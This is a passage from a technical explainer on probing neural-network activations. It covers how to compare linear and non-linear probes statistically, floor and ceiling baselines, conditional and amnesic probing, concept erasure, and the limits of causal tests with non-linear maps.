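The best of many noisy scores usually overstates a probe's true performance. The medical study trained probes on shuffled labels at every second layer of four language models, so the true AUC was about 0.5. The probes' AUC averaged 0.488 across all these layers, but taking the best layer for each model and writing style raised the average to 0.557.

The method of choosing the layer also changed one of the study's main results, the drop in AUC when moving away from textbook style. The drop was 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer for each writing style by its test score, and 0.160 when they picked one layer per model using only textbook-style data.

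Each probe should use the layer where it does best on validation data. The medical study's main comparison ran the neural-network probe at the layer that suited logistic regression, which puts the neural-network probe at a disadvantage. Plotting both probes at every layer avoids having to choose a layer and shows whether a lead persists across neighbouring layers or appears at only one.

### Repeat over random seeds and training sizes

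A neural network's score depends on its starting weights and on the order of its training examples. A researcher should therefore train it with several random seeds and report the average and spread of the scores. Choosing the best seed by test score is the same mistake as choosing the best layer that way. Logistic regression trained to convergence gives the same answer from any starting weights, but its score still changes with the train-test split, so some of the repeated runs should use new splits for both probes.

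Both probes should use the same saved set of activations. According to the medical study, running the same language model on different hardware can change an AUC by about 0.02 through rounding alone, which is as large as many of the differences between probes.

The researcher should then train both probes on, say, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training groups, and plot the scores. If logistic regression has levelled off while the network is still improving, the gap on the full training set is probably smaller than it would be with more data, and a tie may only mean that the network had too little data. If both curves are flat, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to change the result.

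### Report log loss and AUC beside accuracy

Accuracy depends on the cut-off between the two labels, and a good cut-off for one dataset can be useless for another. For the medical probe on Llama-3-8B, the best cut-off was 0.64 on textbook-style text, 0.97 on patients' questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual posts. On clinical notes, the probe on Gemma-3-4B was right 53.5% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5 and 61.5% with the best one. The weights and the ranking were the same both times. (The researchers found the best cut-offs on the test data, so a real user would do somewhat worse.)

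AUC measures how well a probe ranks examples, without depending on a cut-off. Log loss, the average cross-entropy on new data, also tests the probabilities, which matters because a probe can rank well and still be badly overconfident. The medical study grouped predictions by their predicted probability and compared each group's average probability with the share of answers that were correct. The typical difference was 0.34, while a difference below 0.05 usually counts as good.

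Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a probe's scores on separate data, reduced that difference to 0.135. Applying it to both probes is a useful check because it doesn't change how either one ranks the examples. If the network's lead in log loss disappears after scaling, the lead came from better-calibrated probabilities, not a better boundary. Comparisons with the linear probability model have to use AUC and squared error because log loss is undefined for some of its predictions.

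### Compare the probes example by example

Suppose the neural-network probe classifies 870 of 1,000 test examples correctly and logistic regression classifies 850 correctly. Treating these results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 1.55 percentage points for the 2-point gap, and a p-value of about 0.20. That calculation ignores the fact that both probes were tested on the same examples, and that on most of them both were right or both were wrong. Only the examples that exactly one probe got right show a difference between the probes.

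Say the network alone was right on 50 examples and logistic regression alone on 30. If the probes were equally good, each of these 80 examples would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 80 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0

If the probes were equally good, a value this large or larger would occur with probability 0.025, or 0.034 with a common correction for small counts. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the network is probably better, but perhaps by very little.

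The test assumes independent examples. If the 1,000 examples were 500 facts, each stated twice, and each probe always got both statements of a fact right or both wrong, the counts would be 25 and 15 facts. The statistic would be 2.5 and p about 0.11. When groups differ in size, the researcher can use a bootstrap, drawing whole groups at random with replacement, computing the difference between the two probes' scores on that draw, and repeating this a thousand times. This also works for AUC and log loss.

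The medical study resampled whole facts but computed a separate interval for each probe. The intervals of the network and logistic regression overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style, and the study concluded that the network detected no meaningful extra signal. Overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion because the probes were tested on the same questions, so much of the uncertainty in their two scores would cancel in the difference.

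A small p-value doesn't make a gap important. With 100,000 test examples, 4,100 wins for the network and 3,900 for logistic regression also give a statistic of 5.0, but the gap is only 0.2 points. With 100 examples, 5 wins against 3 give the same 2-point gap as before, but p is 0.73. It helps to decide before looking at the scores how large a gap would matter, for instance one larger than the spread between seeds.

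McNemar's test also treats the two trained probes as fixed. It accounts for chance variation in the test sample but not in the seed or the training data, so it can't replace the repeated runs. A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 5% level should expect one or two false positives even if the two probes are equally accurate at every layer.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A statistically solid gap may still concern something that simple features of the input give away. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a decoder can reach from a declared set of simple inputs, without the network's activations. The ceiling is the best score that the network's full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

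U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe that does no better than the simple inputs allow and 1 for a probe that does as well as the full input allows.

One of its examples is scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probes had to predict how precisely a set of cells measures a gene's activity. This depends partly on each cell's sequencing depth, which is known, and partly on how much the cells really differ, which the network has to infer. The floor used only sequencing depth.

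| Dataset | Floor (R²) | Probe (R²) | Ceiling (R²) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The raw scores are much better in the first dataset mostly because of sequencing depth, not because scGPT represents the quantity much better there. The probe recovers a similar share of the headroom in both datasets.

For the New York City places mentioned earlier, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. Linear probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so this dataset can't settle whether the chatbot represents them internally.

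Dividing the gap between two probes' scores by the headroom gives the difference between their values of U. A lead of 0.03 is 30% of the headroom if the floor is 0.90 and the ceiling is 1, but only about 3% if the floor is 0.10. The floor should be the best score from several kinds of decoder, including non-linear ones. In Othello, a linear decoder given only the record of disc placements reached 0.76, and decision trees reached 0.80. Using the linear decoder's score as the floor would attribute 0.04 of a neural-network probe's score to the activations, even though a decoder can reach 0.80 without them.

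The floor and ceiling are usually both estimates. For language models, *How High Is 0.6?* sets the ceiling to 1, which makes a positive U too small. A better decoder for the simple inputs would raise the floor and lower U. When the gap between floor and ceiling is only a few points, U becomes erratic. For example, the education probe scored only about one point below its floor, but its U was −0.24.

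### Conditional probing

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what the activations add to a baseline. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B joined to the activations H. In terms of usable information, the gain is

I(H → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, H)

where H(Y | …) on the right is the lowest log loss that the chosen kind of probe can reach with those inputs. For a continuous label and squared error, the gain is simply the increase in R².

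Hewitt and colleagues used a language model's context-free word vectors as the baseline and asked what deeper layers added. Comparing separate probes on the word vectors and on a deeper layer had made deeper layers look worse than they were, because a layer can gain information about context while losing some about the word itself.

Conditional probing is a better choice than U when the activations may have dropped something that the baseline contains. For example, suppose a label is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. The simple baseline inputs contain only one part, and the activations contain only the other. Either source alone gives an R² of 0.5, so the activations score at the floor and U is 0. Joining the two sources gives an R² of 1, so the conditional gain is 0.5.

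A probe's gain over a baseline doesn't show how much gain was possible, which can mislead when the data change. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a transformer on simulated sets of scientific studies, each an imprecise estimate of the same effect. To weight the studies well, the transformer had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. A linear probe for this variation gained 0.64 in R² over a baseline that used the studies' stated errors. On new data with larger ordinary sampling error, the gain fell to 0.34, but the most a linear decoder could gain had also fallen, from 0.66 to 0.36. The probe still recovered about 95% of the available gain, so the drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation.

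The same method can test a gap between linear and neural-network probes. The researcher fits both kinds of probe to the baseline alone and to the baseline joined to the activations, then compares how much each improves when the activations are added. If the neural network already beats the linear probe by as much on the baseline alone, the activations didn't cause the gap.

### Test the finished probes on changed data

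Held-out examples from the same dataset share its topics, sources and accidental patterns, so the next test is to freeze the probes and apply them to data collected or written differently. If the network's lead disappears there, at least part of it probably came from patterns specific to the training set. The lead can also shrink because the new data leave less room to improve on the simpler probes, so this needs checking too.

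*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* tested probes that predicted language learners' levels from the activations of seven language models, using nine collections of essays in seven languages. The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises an error by the square of its distance in levels. The average across all probes was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on a collection left out of training. Boosted decision trees given only the length of the essay, its sentences and its words scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes' lead over this baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

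Whether the ranking of the probes survived depends on how one picks the layer. The table compares the neural-network classifier with logistic regression.

| Test essays | Network ahead, best layer | Average lead | Network ahead, mean of layers | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | 6 of 7 models | +0.023 | 6 of 7 models | +0.018 |
| Unseen collection | 3 of 7 models | −0.005 | 6 of 7 models | +0.012 |

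On unseen collections, the network's advantage disappears at the best layers, but it only shrinks when averaged over layers. The averages are probably more reliable, because the best layers were chosen using the test scores. The network lost on the layer averages only for Gemma, whose published logistic regression scores are identical to another probe's in every column, which looks like a copying error.

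The medical study varied the writing style while keeping the facts comparable. Under a looser scoring that let some training facts back into the test, the network scored higher than logistic regression in all four styles, by 0.011 to 0.039. The order of the two linear probes depended on the style. Logistic regression beat the difference-of-means probe by about 0.02 on textbook-style text but lost to it by 0.070 on clinical notes, where the difference-of-means probe was ahead on all four models. The study suggests that logistic regression had fitted the training style too closely.

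Changing the exam lowered the logistic probe's AUC more than changing the style did. The AUC fell by 0.12 on one other collection of medical questions and by 0.21, to 0.56, on another. The researchers didn't test the other probes on these collections, so it isn't known whether the neural network would have kept its small lead.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests something different, because it trained new probes on each altered version of its text. It added typing errors to true and false statements, changed their word order, translated them and negated them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear and neural-network probes both started with an AUC of at least 0.96. Both declined at nearly the same rate as the model assigned the text lower probability, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. If odd wording had only moved the information into a non-linear form, the neural-network probe's AUC should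 have declined more slowly.

Retraining can also show whether a probe fails because of the probe itself or because the activations have lost the information. Earlier work had found that non-linear truth probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* trained a new non-linear probe on negated statements, and performance was about the same as on the originals. The activations therefore still separated true statements from false ones, and the earlier probes had failed because they learned the wrong boundary.

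### When every probe fails

If all three probes score at chance, the activations may still hold the label in a code that none of the probes can learn. The smallest recurrent networks used such a code, storing sequences by magnitude.

A linear probe can do poorly because of how it was trained, even when a flat boundary would work. The medical study also tested probes on activations from the first token of the answer. With these activations, logistic regression trained on textbook-style text had an AUC of only 0.566 on clinical notes, while the difference-of-means probe, which is also linear, reached 0.685. A researcher who tried only logistic regression might have concluded that the activations held almost no relevant information.

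When a probe scores far below chance, the activations may still separate the two classes well, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned. Marks and Tegmark trained a difference-of-means probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one is smaller. On LLaMA-2-13B it was right 7% of the time, so reversing every answer would have made it right 93% of the time. A decoder that saw only the wording got every answer wrong, which is why *How High Is 0.6?* doesn't calculate U in such cases.

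If the probes fail to find a label, a researcher can plant a signal in the activations to test what the probes are able to detect. Adding a small fixed vector to the activations of every positive example creates a linear signal of known strength. Adding the vector to half of the positives, subtracting it from the other half and leaving the negatives unchanged creates a non-linear one. If the probes miss the planted signal with the same number of training examples, they could also have missed a real signal of that size. Other layers and tokens are also worth trying, since the network may hold the label there.

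On a test set of 500 balanced examples, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of about 46% to 54%. This rules out a much higher accuracy for those trained probes on similar data, but another kind of probe, or one trained on more examples, could still score higher.

When a probe fails on a layer's activations, training another on the raw input can help explain why. If the raw-input probe succeeds with the same examples, as the bag-of-words probe did on CLIP's captions, the layer has at least made the label harder to recover. If it also fails, the input may not determine the label, or there may be too few examples to learn it, and the scores are not evidence that the network lost anything.

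## Does the network itself use the information in the form the probe reads?

A probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses the information in the form the probe reads. The information may have no effect on the network's output, or the network may use it in a different form. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes. These tests can also mislead, because deleting one feature often damages others, and a flexible enough non-linear edit can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm.

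### Features the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a neural-network probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense from the networks' activations, using a separate set of sentences in both tenses.

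For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

In a simpler test, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer activations, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

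Current models also hold information that doesn't show in their answers. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a photograph contained a particular kind of object, but never asked about people. A linear probe on the residual stream predicted with 0.94 accuracy whether the photograph also showed a person. A linear probe given only the model's scores for "yes" and "no" scored 0.50, which is chance. A probe on several hundred of the model's highest token scores reached 0.92, so the information did affect other parts of the output.

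### The case for linear access

After a rescaling step, every later part of a transformer takes weighted sums of the residual stream. Attention uses them to determine which positions to read from and what to copy, the feed-forward block to compute its hidden units, and the final layer to score the possible next tokens. Any of these parts can extract a linearly accessible label in one step, while other labels require more computation first.

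The argument is strongest at the final layer. If h is the final activation vector and wₛ and wₜ are the weights for two tokens, the difference between the tokens' scores is

(wₛ − wₜ)·h

Information in h can change the model's preference between these tokens only by changing this weighted sum.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, derive a theorem from this feature of the architecture. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every token position, and that both the final layer and the path by which attention copies information are linear maps. They call a feature f communicable if it takes the same value in more than one context and a weighted sum of a linear map's outputs reveals that value. In symbols, there are weights φ such that, for every context c,

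φ·(Wh(c)) = g(f(c))

where W is the linear map and g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem states that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

In the proof, setting w = Wᵀφ turns the left side into w·h(c), a weighted sum of the activations. Two contexts with the same value of f must therefore have the same weighted sum, so any difference between their activation vectors is at right angles to w. But the definition of a communicable feature already assumes that the feature can be read with a weighted sum. The theorem shows what follows from that assumption, and doesn't show that a network must store every feature it uses in a linearly readable form.

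Linear codes could also be common because of the structure that models learn. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that activations encode pairs of contents and roles. "The actor will see the chef", for example, contains the pairs actor–subject, see–verb and chef–object. The paper describes the representation as a linear transformation of the sum of f ⊗ r over all pairs, where f is the content's vector, r is the role's vector, and f ⊗ r contains the product of every number in f with every number in r. When the role vectors are linearly independent and the transformation loses no information, weighted sums of the activations can recover the content in any role.

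Zhang and McCoy used this formula to construct linear probes that performed about as well as ordinary trained ones. They also tested whether small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers used information in the form the formula describes. When they replaced the networks' activation vectors with vectors built from the formula, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average.

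### Later layers can also use a non-linear code

The weighted sums are only the first step of what a later layer does. A feed-forward block computes

W₂ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

although many models use a smoother function than ReLU. This has the same form as a neural-network probe with one hidden layer, and the block's hidden layer is usually several times wider than h. If a small neural-network probe can read a label from a layer, a feed-forward block could do so too.

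The text classifier stored "country" as a distance from zero along an axis. If x is the position on that axis, then ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, so two hidden units are enough to turn the distance into a number that the next layer can read with a single weight.

Attention doesn't rule out such codes either. If it copies x to another token, a later feed-forward block can still compute |x| there. Attention also multiplies activations from two tokens to compute how much information to move from one to the other, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may fall outside their theorem.

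In one of their own experiments, Saurez and colleagues found a transformer relying on a code that a linear probe can't read well. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear final layer with a neural network. With this final layer, the transformer got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs the transformer instead arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. They conclude that a linear final layer forces features into linear form. Ordinary transformers have non-linear feed-forward blocks throughout, so the experiment also suggests that non-linear codes are possible in earlier layers.

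It is less clear whether language models use non-linear codes in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable it stored non-linearly. But most causal studies had tested only for linear storage, so they could easily have missed one.

### Deleting what a linear probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting information from BERT, a language model from 2018, and measuring how well it still predicted words. Their method trains a linear probe with weights w and removes its direction from every activation vector:

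h′ = h − (w·h)w / |w|²

The new vector has w·h′ = 0, so that probe no longer works. They then trained another probe on the edited vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and before any deletion it predicted about 94% of them correctly.

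| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
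| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could read phrase starts well, but deleting them didn't hurt word prediction. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion was only 0.085, though six properties are too few to say much about the true relationship. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted labels and retrained the word-prediction step. For the 45 tags, word accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that most of the damage came from losing the tags.

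Deleting information at one layer tests only whether later computation uses it. BERT may have finished using information about phrase boundaries before its last layer. Deleting that information at certain middle layers did somewhat lower its accuracy at predicting masked words.

Later layers can also restore a deleted label. After Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 tags from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The deletion removed only what linear probes could read, so later layers could apparently rebuild the tags from the remaining information.

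### What a neural-network probe adds to the test

Fitting a neural-network probe after a linear deletion shows whether the label is still available in another form. Together with the change in output, its score suggests different explanations:

| Output after linear deletion | New neural-network probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse than after random deletion | At chance | The network used the label or something correlated with it |
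| Much worse than after random deletion | Still reads the label | The network needed the linear part and couldn't make do with the rest |
| Unchanged | Still reads the label | The network ignores the label or uses a non-linear code |
| Unchanged | At chance | Later layers probably don't need the label |

If the output doesn't change after a deletion, the network may still use the information. In the "country" code, for example, the class averages nearly coincide, so deleting what linear probes can read would remove almost nothing. The classifier would detect countries as well as before, even though it depends on the information.

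Researchers have to train new probes after the edit, because an old probe can fail even if the edit removed no information. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines an edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them. If h′ = Ah and A is invertible, the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same score on h′ as w gave on h, so a new linear probe can do as well as before. But the network's later layers keep their old weights, so its output may still change.

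### Deletion can damage other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that deleting a concept can harm a classifier that never used it. This can happen when the concept is correlated with the classifier's task, because the probe may then put weight on features that belong to the task.

Suppose a layer has two activations, p for the concept and m for the task, and a classifier uses only the sign of m. In 80% of examples, (p, m) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and in the other 20% it is (3, −1) or (−3, 1), with both cases in each pair equally common. The sign of p always identifies the concept, so a probe could ignore m and still be correct on every example. But logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which gives p and m equal weights. Every example is 1.41 away from that boundary,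 while most would be only 1 away from a boundary that used p alone.

Deleting the probe's direction replaces m with

m′ = (m − p)/2

This is 0 in 80% of examples, so the classifier can now only guess on those. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, even though it never used p.

The two controls in amnesic probing wouldn't reveal this mistake. In a wide layer, a random direction would barely overlap with m, so deleting it would barely lower the classifier's accuracy. Giving back the concept label, coded as +1 or −1, would restore the accuracy, because 2m′ plus the label has the same sign as m in every example.

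Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real text classifiers. They trained a model to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples with the same value of the concept "contains a negation word" so that the classifier couldn't rely on it. They then repeatedly deleted information about negation, using data in which negation was correlated with contradiction. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

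### More precise deletions

Newer methods delete far fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with the original method and two alternatives. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before deletion was 94.1%.

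| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated probes, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. The two newer methods did more harm than random deletion every time. Their results support the original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect of deleting the 45 tags is between 23 and 29 points, down from about 80.

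For a label with two values, LEACE needs to delete only one direction. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to delete negation from BERT's sixth layer, which lowered accuracy on one test from 59% to 45.7%.

Even precise methods for removing a feature from the activations can't avoid damaging correlated features. To prevent every linear probe from detecting the feature, a method must make the average activation the same for each class, and this changes any other feature whose average differs between the classes.

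Non-linear erasure would remove the information that linear methods leave for non-linear probes to recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that makes the class distributions match, which reduced probes to near-random accuracy in some settings. The concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but this also left less room for other information.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each activation vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between z and the label. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the label, no probe of any kind can recover the label from z, and z keeps everything else in x. Training on limited data doesn't guarantee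 either condition. The proof assumes that the label is independent of the other information in x. Simai and colleagues note that without this assumption, it may be impossible to delete the label completely and preserve everything else, the same difficulty Kumar and colleagues raised.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can also swap a feature's value between two inputs, rather than delete the feature, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. A language model should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm first works out whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person.

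To test whether a model follows this algorithm, researchers use an invertible map φ that converts an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which represent the giver's position. They copy those coordinates from one sentence to another, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the model finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers train φ to maximise this score, then test it on new sentences. Most studies require φ to be linear, usually a rotation, but the general theory allows any invertible map.

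Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the linearity requirement, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
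- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If no two inputs share an activation vector, a complex enough φ can identify the input from h. It can then perform the computation that the researcher was looking for in the network, by arranging the coordinates so that each swap produces a vector from which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

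The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They tested the algorithm for names on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly on models of every size when the models had random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and approached 100% only once it was fully trained.

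A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find variables that the network doesn't compute. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect the network to store the variable linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for a better score.

### What this means for causal tests with non-linear probes

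A successful non-linear edit is weak evidence if researchers trained it to produce the right output. The same kind of edit should also fail in control cases, such as a copy of the network with random weights, and it should work on new content. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map scored low on names absent from its training data, so it had not found a general variable for the giver's position.

The theorem applies less directly to edits guided by a probe trained only to predict a label, since nobody chose that probe for its effect on the output. As with the non-linear edits to Othello-GPT, a successful edit still doesn't show how the model stores the information.

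Researchers can also restrict a non-linear edit to the form that a specific hypothesis predicts, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion code. Their edit to the smallest networks depended on scaling each token correctly for its position. This is better evidence for the code than a successful edit with an unrestricted map would have been.

Linear edits also need controls. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may partly learn the task itself.
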